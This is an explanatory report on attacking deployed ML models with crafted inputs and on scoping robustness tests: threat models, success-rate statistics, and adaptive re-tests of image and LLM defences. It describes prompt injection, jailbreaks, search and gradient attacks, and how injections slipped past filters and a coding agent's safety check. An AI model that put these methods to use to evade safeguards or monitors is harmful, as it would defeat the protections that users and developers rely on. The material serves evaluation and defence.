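# Manipulating Deployed AI Models Through Crafted Inputs, and Scoping Adversarial Tests to a Threat Model

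## Attacks through inputs and the parts of a threat model

A machine-learning model turns an input (a photograph, a file, a typed request) into an output (a label, a reply, sometimes an action on a computer). An attacker who controls part of the input can often shape it so that the output is wrong or is something the developer meant to prevent. The attacker does not need access to the developer's machines and does not change the model, unlike in poisoning, where someone tampers with the training data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the earliest known instances of these attacks to 1988, and by 2004 researchers had shown that altered messages could get past the simple classifiers in spam filters.

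Attackers can make most deployed models fail this way. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* listed vulnerabilities in every system that the institute, a government body, had tested. The newest models are vulnerable too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that runs contests in breaking AI models, covers a November 2026 contest with 24 models. Entrants broke the hardest model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 0.3% of attempts and the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, on 11.4%.

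The effort needed to find an input that works varies widely between models. The UK institute needed about 40 times as much expert effort to break one model as another released six months earlier; UKTN (2025), a technology news site, reported this as a rise from minutes to several hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that an attacker's costs varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models in July 2026. Knowing only that some input works therefore tells a deployer very little. It is more useful to ask who could find that input, how much time or money the search would take, and what would happen once they had it.

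### Three kinds of attack

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. For example, if an attacker changes the pixels in a photograph of a cat by amounts too small to notice, an image classifier may label it a loaf of bread. The attacker is whoever supplies the input, and the target is whoever relies on the answer, such as a mail provider or a bank that checks faces. Research on images typically uses invisible changes, but an adversarial example doesn't require them. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) include any input crafted to trigger an incorrect answer. They also distinguish attacks that need one particular wrong label from attacks for which any wrong label will do. The second kind is easier, because an input that produces the particular wrong label also meets the broader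 goal.

A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. Suppose a school's homework assistant will explain a sum but won't give out the answer key, and a pupil gets the key by asking for a scene from a play in which a teacher reads it aloud. The user is attacking the developer, and anyone harmed is usually outside the conversation. A *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that works on most requests in a harmful domain, so the attacker doesn't need a new one for each request. Testers set their own thresholds for "most", so two techniques reported as universal jailbreaks may work on quite different shares of requests.

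In *prompt injection*, a third party places instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them. For example, a recipe site might hide a line in its pages telling AI assistants to recommend a certain brand of flour. When a reader asks her assistant for a summary, the brand appears in it. The reader is misled, and NIST notes that the harm often falls on the model's own user. Language models are vulnerable because they receive instructions and data through the same channel, and nothing reliably marks which is which. NIST calls this attack *indirect* prompt injection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, omit "indirect" and distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking by intent. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the intent of the user.

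Which *safeguards* can help depends on who is attacking whom. Safeguards are all the measures meant to stop misuse, such as training a model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. For example, a developer can suspend a jailbreaker's account, but the owner of the recipe site has no account to suspend.

### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

A *threat model* states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, and testers use it to design their tests. A claim that a model resisted attack is incomplete unless it specifies all four.

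NIST sorts attackers' goals into making a system unavailable, making it produce wrong or hostile output, extracting private information, and, for generative models, getting around restrictions on use. A test needs a much narrower goal than these, because the same safeguards can be strong against one goal and weak against another. A single figure for "jailbreak resistance" would hide such differences. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content.

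In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the threat model for a jailbreak test as a triple, (s, D, C), where s is the rule for deciding whether a response counts as a success, D is a distribution over the requests an attacker might want answered, and C holds the remaining conditions, including the attacker's information and resources. The notation is useful mainly for exposing gaps in published tests. Many never state s, and their requests are a poor sample of any D worth worrying about. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the set's ten requests on political activities would, if answered, clearly break the policy in question.

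Fenaux and Kerschbaum divide an attacker's possible knowledge into information about the model, the data, the training process and the defence. In their survey of published attacks, information about the model helped attackers most, as is commonly believed, but attackers without it did almost as well if they knew a good deal about the training data or the training process. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore protects less than it seems to if the training data are public.

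An *attack budget* is the queries, money, computing power and skilled time that an attacker may spend. It varies by orders of magnitude between kinds of model. According to NIST, recent methods can evade an image classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. A well-known automated attack on language models makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to optimise a string of 20 tokens (the word fragments these models process). *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that two of its four models broke for under $300 each, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the other two below an estimated $14,000.

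Researchers disagree about whether a test should limit the attacker's budget. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no limit, because they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. That is a reasonable standard for judging a published defence, but the price of an attack matters to a company about to release a homework assistant, because few people will pay thousands of dollars for an answer key.

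### Access, from weights down to content alone

An attacker with *white-box access* has the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and can use them to compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. Anyone can get this access to an *open-weight model* by downloading its weights. The attacker can then run queries on their own hardware, so the developer can't count or block them. Few attackers of closed commercial models have this access. NIST's reason for testing under such strong assumptions is that they represent the worst case, so a system that withstands an attacker with white-box access should also withstand one with less.

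*Black-box access* means that the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, but systems differ in how much their outputs reveal. Those that reveal the most return scores along with the answer, such as the probability that the model gives to each label or each possible next word. An attacker can use these scores to see whether a failed attempt came close. For example, if a classifier still labels an altered image of a cat as a cat, but its confidence has dropped from 95% to 70%, the attacker has made progress. With enough scores, the attacker can estimate the model's gradients without having its weights.

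Most chatbot users see only the finished text, without any scores. The equivalent for a classifier is seeing only the label. An image labeled "cat" with 95% confidence then looks the same as one labeled "cat" with 70% confidence, so the attacker has to find inputs on the border between two labels and search along it, which usually takes more queries. Text reveals more than a label, though. If a reply refuses half of a request and answers the other half, the attacker can see which half to rework.

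Some systems return only a yes/no signal, such as whether an email bounces or a scanner blocks an upload, so each query yields at most one bit of information. Attackers can work with this, even without the model's gradients, when the reward is large enough. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me, which several US state agencies used for unemployment claims, detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. Some people wore masks, and others held up pictures or video of someone else. NIST also recounts a later case in which, according to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wearing various wigs got fake driver's licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

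Fenaux and Kerschbaum define the order of these levels precisely. One source of information dominates another if an efficient computation can turn the first into the second. Weights dominate scores because anyone with the weights can run the model and read the scores. Scores dominate labels because the label is the option with the highest score. Neither conversion works in reverse. They also track the number of queries left for each kind of query access, since an attacker who can see the scores a thousand times can learn more than one who can see them ten times.

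*Content-only access* is the narrowest kind. The attacker cannot query the victim's system and controls only text or images that it will read, a capability NIST calls resource control. The owner of the recipe site, for example, edits her page without seeing how any visitor's assistant responds to it. If the assistant is a commercial product, she can still buy a subscription and test her attack on her own copy. Otherwise, she can test it on a similar system, because attacks often transfer from one model to another. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode of September 2026, describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on frontier systems. Anyone who lists "no queries" in a threat model should therefore specify which systems the attacker cannot query.

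### Knowing the defence, and adapting to it

Access means the parts of a system an attacker can use or inspect, and it is separate from what the attacker knows about the defence. Someone who can only use a chat window may have read the paper describing the filter behind it, while someone with a model's full weights may not know that the deployed version has a filter.

Security testing usually assumes that the attacker knows the defence. This convention goes back to *Kerckhoffs's principle*, named after the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. The principle is practical because designs leak through publications, former staff and patient probing, and an organisation can change a key in minutes but may need months to replace a design. It fits AI safeguards a little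 awkwardly, since most of them have no key and depend entirely on their design for protection.

Nasr and colleagues measured how much secrecy helped MELON, a defence that guards an AI agent against prompt injection by running the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If both runs take the same actions, the instructions probably came from the content the agent read and not from the user. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time when it was given no information about this design, and 95% of the time when it was given full details. Secrecy lowered the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points, but the defence still failed about three times in four, too often for the secrecy to be useful.

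A *static attack* is fixed in advance; the usual example is a list of last year's jailbreaks. An *adaptive attack* is designed or adjusted against the particular defence under test, so the attacker's knowledge of the target matters most here. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences adaptively and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and they catch attackers who copy something from a forum, but they are weak evidence of how a defence will fare against anyone more determined.

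### What an attack success rate counts

The *attack success rate* is the share of either attempts or attacker goals on which an attack works. Readers can hardly interpret the rate without knowing which one a report uses. Gray Swan's contest figures are per attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that in jailbreak research the rate, despite its name, is nearly always a share of goals. A goal counts as achieved if the attack meets the study's rule for success, which may allow one try or hundreds.

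They trace the confusion through an earlier study that reported 89% success for one jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from picking the best of 392 responses to each request, the 31% from a single response. To check how much repetition alone can do, they gave the 160 requests mentioned above, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. They sent each request 50 times, with more random sampling than usual. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Asking once had produced a success rate of 31% in an earlier test. Many of the sophisticated methods that other researchers had tried on the same model scored below 60%.

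The judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success, also introduces error. If the true success rate is α, and the judge recognises a share T of real successes but wrongly flags a share F of failures, the measured rate will average Tα + F(1 − α). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly missed successes on the second. When the true rate is only 1%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures will report about 2.9%, most of which comes from false alarms.

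### Repeated tries, and tests with no successes

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a 98% chance in 392 tries, the number in the study above. Even against the hardest model in Gray Swan's contest, where 0.3% of attempts succeeded, an attacker would have a 26% chance over 100 tries and a 95% chance over 1,000.

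The last calculation is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects another. Neither assumption holds very well. Goals differ in difficulty, for example. Suppose 100 goals have an average success rate of 1% per try. If each has exactly a 1% chance, an attacker who tries each goal 100 times will reach about 63 of them. If one goal succeeds every time and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but the attacker reaches only one goal, however many tries they make. Putting an average rate into the formula therefore tends to overstate how many goals an attacker will reach by trying repeatedly.

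An attacker who learns from failures has a better chance of success. If 50 failed tries teach someone enough to raise the chance per try from 1% to 2%, the chance of success within 100 tries goes from 63% to 78%, and real attackers can improve much faster than that. The developer may also be learning, and may close the account at the tenth suspicious message, so the number of tries, k, never reaches 100.

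The same algebra shows how little a clean result proves. If the true chance is p, a run of n independent trials with no success has probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3, and for small p the term ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Hence

p ≈ 3/n.

If all 300 trials of an attack fail, the probability p that a single attempt succeeds could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts in an afternoon has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

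This bound too assumes independent trials, and it covers only attacks of the kind that the testers tried. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, a commentary by a technology adviser, describes a case where the second limit mattered. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to test how well an automatic safety check in its coding agent, Claude Code, resisted prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and the attack success rate was 0.00%. If all 720 runs are treated as independent, the bound is about 0.4%. If repeating a scenario adds little information, the effective number of trials is nearer 72 and the bound nearer 4%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built an attack for this product that was not among the 72 scenarios, and it succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time. His sample was small, so the exact rate is uncertain, but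 chance does not plausibly explain the difference between 4% and 60%.

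## Published defences re-tested by attackers who adapt

Researchers who publish a defence usually attack it themselves first and report how well it held. Since 2017, other researchers have re-tested many of these defences with attacks designed to break them, and most of the defences have failed. Image classifiers have the longest record of such re-tests. The attacker's problem there can be stated exactly in mathematical terms, and outsiders can often attack the same model that the defence's designers tested.

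### Searching for a change that fools a classifier

A classifier's *loss* is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. A developer trains the model by adjusting its weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, θ for the weights, L for the loss and δ for the change to the image. The attacker's problem is then

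maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), where no entry of δ exceeds ε in either direction.

The limit ε keeps the change hard to see. Computers store each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255, and a common limit in research is 8 steps up or down for each value, written 8/255.

The standard method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), although in this use it climbs. The gradient shows, for every colour value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. At each step the attacker computes the gradient, moves every value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. In symbols,

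x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇L)],

where "sign" keeps only the direction of each entry of the gradient and Π, the projection, does the pulling back.

Take an imaginary classifier that looks at three brightness values, a, b and c, and decides between "cat" and "bread". It computes a margin m = 0.2a − 0.3b + 0.1c + 10, gives "cat" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and has as its loss the negative logarithm of that probability. The attacker raises the loss by lowering a and c and raising b. With α = 3 and ε = 8, the attack goes like this:

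| Step | a, b, c | Margin | Probability of "cat" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100, 120, 90 | 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 97, 123, 87 | 1.2 | 77% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 94, 126, 84 | −0.6 | 35% | 1.04 |
| 3 | 92, 128, 82 | −1.8 | 14% | 1.95 |

The label flips at step 2. At step 3 each value would have ended 9 away from where it started, so the projection limits that distance to 8.

None of the three values moved far, but their small effects added up. A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 values, so each needs only about a thousandth as much influence to produce the same total shift. Because the toy classifier is linear, its gradient never changes, and one step of 8 would have worked just as well. In a neural network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the attacker has to keep recomputing it.

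### What each loss of access costs

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute a gradient on their own hardware with one forward and one backward pass through the network, but an attacker who sees only scores has to estimate the gradient. In the simplest method, *central differences*, the attacker raises one colour value by a small amount h and records the loss, lowers the original value by h and records the loss again, then divides the difference between the two losses by 2h. Repeating this for every colour value in a 32-by-32 colour image takes 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 queries for a single gradient, so a 20-step attack takes 122,880. At 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of one well-known classifier, a single gradient takes 536,406 queries.

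Few attackers would make that many queries. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024) surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers, including ones that need fewer queries. Some estimate the gradient along a few well-chosen random directions. Others try random changes and keep those that help, without using the gradient. One of these, the Square Attack, needed 2,317 queries on average in a test where it always succeeded.

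The search is much harder when the attacker sees only the label. The attacker typically starts from a picture that already has the desired wrong label, then moves it towards the original while keeping that label. In a comparison by Suya and colleagues, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks that used every score almost always succeeded.

In the same comparison, attacks that were also given the confidence of the top label mostly did worse than an attack that used the label alone. Extra information can't make the attacker's task harder, since the attacker can ignore it. The likelier explanation is that researchers have neglected this setting. Only one of the 164 attacks was designed for it, although many commercial services return exactly this much information. A published success rate therefore depends on how much effort researchers have put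 into a setting, as well as on how much information the attacker gets.

An attacker who can't query the target can train or download a *substitute* model, run PGD on it, and hope the result transfers to the target. Substitutes also help an attacker who can query the target. Suya and colleagues first tried images that fooled four substitutes and ran the Square Attack only where those images failed, which cut the average number of queries from 2,317 to 117.

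Fenaux and Kerschbaum compiled success rates from published attacks and grouped them by what the attacker knew. Against undefended classifiers of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, attackers who had the weights succeeded on 96 to 100% of images. Attackers who saw only scores or only labels succeeded on 98 to 99%, far above the 20% for label-only attacks in the other survey. The difference is probably due to the task, since any wrong label counted as a success here. Three transfer attacks averaged 72%, 80% and 93%, while a fourth had a success rate of only 19%. All these rates include images that the classifiers would have got wrong anyway, about a quarter of the total for the models where Fenaux and Kerschbaum had that figure.

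Transfer attacks have worked well when the target was undefended and the attacker knew its training data. The strongest transfer attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 pictures, used a substitute model trained on the target's own training data. It reached a 93% success rate against undefended models but only 22% against one with a well-tested defence, and that model already misclassified 13% of unaltered images. Suya and colleagues point out that a real attacker is more likely to have plenty of roughly similar data than the same data, and they found hardly any attacks designed for that case. Researchers still lack good measurements of how well transfer attacks work against products with private training data.

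They also found that researchers often stop transfer attacks too soon. Published comparisons commonly run attacks for 10 steps, or 40 when the attacker needs one particular wrong label. One attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when they ran it longer. The attacks fooled the substitute models almost at once, but success against the real target kept rising long afterwards. Testing a defence with the shorter attack therefore makes it look much stronger than it is.

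### Defences that hid the gradient

An obvious defence against PGD is *adversarial training*, which runs the attack during training and teaches the model the right label for every altered image the attack produces. This is slow, because each training step includes a many-step attack, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. By 2018 several groups had reported defences that stopped PGD without these drawbacks.

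Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. All nine had been presented as robust against an attacker with full white-box access, but without mathematical proof. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, the paper's term for gradients that no longer lead to the altered images that fool the model, even though those images still exist. An attack that follows the gradient can therefore fail on a model that is still vulnerable.

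One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising it to 0.68 changes nothing, while raising it past 0.7 flips a digit. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD can't use it to choose which changes to make. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to get the model's answers but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Their attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0% under changes of up to 8/255, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack.

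A second group of defences used randomness. One resized every image by a random amount and padded the edges, so a gradient computed for one resizing was misleading for the next. Its designers dismissed attacking a larger range of resizings as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten.

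Other defences cleaned the image through many rounds of computation before classifying it. The gradient becomes very small or very large as it is computed back through these rounds, and the PixelDefend paper set aside an attack on the whole system partly for that reason. Athalye and colleagues used a simpler approximation of the cleaning step to compute the gradient, and their attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

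The attacks broke six of the seven defences completely, leaving accuracy between 0 and 9%, and broke the seventh partly, succeeding 45% of the time. The two defences that did not hide their gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not push their accuracy below what their designers had claimed. The better known of the two, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the model less robust. The combination's accuracy was 30%, not the claimed 80%, because the model had trained against an attack too weak to find its mistakes.

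Several of these failures were visible in the designers' own results. The adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding was 80% accurate against a white-box attack but only 67% accurate against images transferred from another model. A working white-box attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much as the transferred images did, because an attacker with the weights can do anything that an attacker without them can. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs: one large step beats many small ones, random guessing finds altered images that PGD misses, allowing a larger change does not bring more success, or an attack with no limit on the change sometimes fails, even though the attacker could simply replace the picture. Any developer can run these checks in a few hours, and a failed check means that the test is broken, whether or not the defence works.

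### Thirteen defences whose designers had tried to adapt

In 2017 hardly any designers tested their defences against adaptive attacks. A third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether this better testing had produced better defences. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to cover different ideas, and got past all thirteen. In most cases accuracy fell to that of a model with no new defence. Twelve of the thirteen design teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

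Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for their attacks. They found that designers had often reused an "adaptive" attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Many designers had also built attacks that were too complicated. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, and often targeted the one or two components that the defence mainly relied on.

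Some attacks also failed because they maximised the wrong measure. Suppose a defence classifies images and also rejects any that look suspicious. An attack that maximises only the classifier's error may produce images that the detector rejects. Running it longer will not help then, because the images that score best are the ones rejected. Tramèr and colleagues call such a measure inconsistent and found several in use. This fault is harder to spot than a hidden gradient, because the search runs smoothly and its score rises steadily.

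"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that testers cannot automate adaptive attacks and have to tune each one to its defence. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences it re-tested. The value of a test therefore depends on the skill and persistence of the people who ran it, which anyone buying or approving a defence cannot judge from a table of results.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences by hand rather than at random, and they don't claim that the underlying ideas are worthless. Still, the designers had good reason to find these flaws before publication. They had the code, the weights and a good understanding of their own systems, but they seem to have lacked the motive to keep trying after an attack failed.

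### The image benchmark in 2026

Adversarial training has survived these re-tests, and researchers have improved it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests adversarially trained models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. A fixed set can work here because the leaderboard excludes some kinds of defence, such as classifiers with zero gradients, which would defeat a standard attack without being robust.

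*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 98 CIFAR-10 models from this leaderboard, the newest from 2024. Under changes of up to 8/255, the models classify 53% of images correctly on average, and the most robust classifies 75%. The model of Madry and colleagues scored 47% in 2018 at practically the same limit, so the best result has risen by about 28 percentage points. CIFAR-10 has only ten categories and tiny pictures, yet an attacker with the weights can still fool the best model on one image in four, with changes that most people wouldn't notice.

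Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The most robust model classifies 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, so Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models scored 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet, where the permitted change is only half as large. Papers on robust models rarely report this loss because they leave out the ordinary model.

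*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models and doesn't carry over from one kind of change to another. A model trained against faint changes spread across the whole picture gains little protection against a bright sticker in one corner. Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but it typically covers changes even smaller than those the eye can miss. After more than ten years of work, the best defence protects against one precisely defined attacker, most of the time.

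### Twelve defences for language models

By 2025 researchers had published many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and most had tested them against fixed lists of known attacks or generic automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues thought this testing was worse than that used for image classifiers ten years earlier. Their team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, two universities and a few smaller organisations, and included two of the researchers behind the 2020 re-test.

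The re-tests covered three levels of attacker access: the model's full weights, its scores for each possible next word, and its finished text only. They used four families of attack, all of which repeat a loop of proposing an input, scoring the response and keeping the most promising attempts.

- Gradient attacks adapt the image methods to text. They work badly, because words come in discrete steps and a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues used one against a single defence.
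- In the reinforcement-learning attacks, a second language model proposes inputs, sees the response and a score, and revises its proposal over five rounds. Training then adjusts that model's weights towards whatever scored well. It also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
- Search attacks keep a pool of candidate inputs. One language model rewrites the better candidates, another grades the results from 1 to 10, and the process stops after 800 queries to the target.
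- People attacked by hand in an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the best result by an automated attack against each defence. Where that result depends on the underlying model, the figure is for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | How it works | Threat | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Injection | 99% |
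| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside content | Injection | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective instruction | Jailbreak | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | Jailbreak | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | Injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | Injection | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters inputs | Injection | 90% |
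| PromptGuard | Filters inputs | Injection | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | Injection | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters inputs | Injection | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a hidden key | Injection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | Injection | 89% (95% on Llama 3.3 70B) |

The near-zero rates in the original papers include MetaSecAlign's 2% on AgentDojo, which simulates office and travel tasks where an agent reads content an attacker may have tampered with.

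The contrast is sharpest for the two prompting defences against injection, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues compare a 1% success rate for AgentDojo's own fixed attack with a rate above 95% for their search attack. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on a model that already had special training against injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time with no defence, 28% with Spotlighting and 21% with Prompt Sandwiching, so Spotlighting did very little for that model even against the fixed attack.

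On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defence. Anyone who had tested Spotlighting only on this model with this attack would have recorded a perfect score and might have credited the defence, even though the model resisted the attack without it. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting may have helped somewhat, but the search was run only once per scenario, and results varied a good deal between runs. Both models are now more than a year old, and the figures are better evidence about testing methods than about current products.

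Successful injections often looked like ordinary office business, such as a note that some routine step had to come first, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a great deal of harmless text. The tested filters already blocked some harmless text. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its legitimate tasks with no defence, but only 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. PIGuard resisted attacks relatively well, but it cut the number of legitimate tasks completed by nearly half. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to add and stop careless attackers.

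The study deliberately left out "plan-then-execute" designs, in which the agent settles its list of actions before it reads any outside content, so nothing in that content can add an action. The attacks would have been bound to fail against these designs in most of the chosen scenarios. The designs make agents less useful and suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can know what to do next. Because the study excluded them, the failure of twelve defences that ask a model to recognise or ignore bad instructions is not evidence about designs that limit what those instructions can do.

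People did better than the automated search. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. However, this compares one run of a program with up to 500 people. The best participant succeeded in 75%, and the other two people who tried all 29 did worse than the search. A simple program easily outdoes any human at attacking image classifiers, but a test of a language model that uses only automated attacks is likely to miss weaknesses that a patient person would find.

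### Whether "broken" means cheap to break

Nasr and colleagues set no limit on the attacker's resources and didn't study how hard each defence is to break. One objection is that a defence can still be adequate for a low-stakes system even if a team of experts can break it in a week. Most attackers don't have a research team, and a defence that made an attack take a hundred times as much effort would be valuable even if it eventually failed.

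They reply that security researchers have long assumed a capable attacker, so that a test measures the strength of the defence and not the limits of whoever attacked it. Under this assumption, a defence can still rely on computational difficulty, as modern encryption does, if breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has. Athalye and colleagues had argued much the same in 2018, saying that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

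How much a defence delays attackers still matters to a company deciding whether to install it, and the study has some evidence on this. The search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first working injection against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 14 and 46 with the various defences in place. No defence raised the median fourfold on any of the four models tested. These medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, so they somewhat understate the delay, but there is no sign of a hundredfold increase. They also count only queries to the target, and the study does not report what the attacking models cost to run. Estimating the cost of an attack in dollars takes a different kind of study, such as FAR.AI's.

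The human contest gives the objection more support, at least for MELON. The share of submissions that succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was 11.1% without MELON and 0.4% with it. If every submission had the same chance, an attacker would need about 250 attempts on average instead of about 9. Results for spotlighting were mixed, with success per submission falling from 10.9% to 2.7% on xAI's Grok 4 but rising from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each comparison used a single scenario, and different people may have attempted the two versions, so only large differences mean much. The difference for MELON was large, and it would matter to a company that could detect and block someone after 20 failures.

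The other reason for caution is that the attackers saw feedback that someone with content-only access could get only by first rehearsing on a copy of the system. The search attack on filters received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, and contest participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. AgentDojo results also don't measure how well injections work against live products.

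### Auditing the test itself

If a defence can score well because the attack was weak, developers need a way to check the attack. Two papers from 2026 try to provide one for image classifiers.

*Auto-ART* (2026) describes software that runs robustness tests automatically and looks for hidden gradients. It flagged 11 of 12 models known to have them, but with so few models, the reported margin of error allows a true detection rate as low as 64%. The software also includes a screening score, which ranked ten models in nearly the same order as AutoAttack in about a thirtieth of the time. These results are consistent with the view of Tramèr and colleagues that testers can't automate adaptive attacks. A program can check for a fault that someone has already described, and hidden gradients have been well described since 2018. It would probably miss an inconsistent measure of success or a mistake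 that nobody has yet made.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, plant weak spots on purpose. Before training, they choose a small share of the training images, the ones that were easiest to push across a border between two labels in an earlier model. They replace each image's correct label with the runner-up, so a picture of a cat might be labelled "dog". They then train the model with its defence as usual. Finally, they check whether changing the planted images that the model has learned to mislabel by up to 8/255 can bring back the original label.

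Against the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.8% of correctly classified test images. On the planted images, the attack succeeded 91.1% of the time and typically needed smaller changes. The 91.1% does not estimate how often an attacker would succeed against ordinary images, because Jung and Szyller selected the planted images for their weakness, and the attack on them pushes the model back towards the correct answer, which the rest of the training data supports.

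The audit does show that average accuracy under attack can hide how badly a model does on its weakest inputs. Two models with the same average might differ greatly on those inputs, and an attacker who can choose the picture will target them. The main experiments were limited to one small network and CIFAR-10, and an outside evaluator can't run the audit on a finished model, because the false labels have to be added before training starts.

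## Malware and phishing detectors

Malware detectors, which look for harmful programs, and phishing detectors, which look for fake web pages that steal passwords, have faced opponents with a financial motive for decades, whereas few people earn money by fooling a research image classifier. These opponents must also alter a program so that it still runs, or a page so that it still deceives someone. Tests on photographs mostly leave out this constraint.

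### Changes that keep the attack working

Many malware detectors reduce a file to a list of *features*, measurable properties such as its size or the text it contains, and then classify the list. An attacker can often find a change to the list that makes the model classify the file as harmless, but sometimes no working program can have the changed features. According to *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study on Windows malware, gradient attacks can succeed against such detectors only if the attacker can make the chosen changes in a real file.

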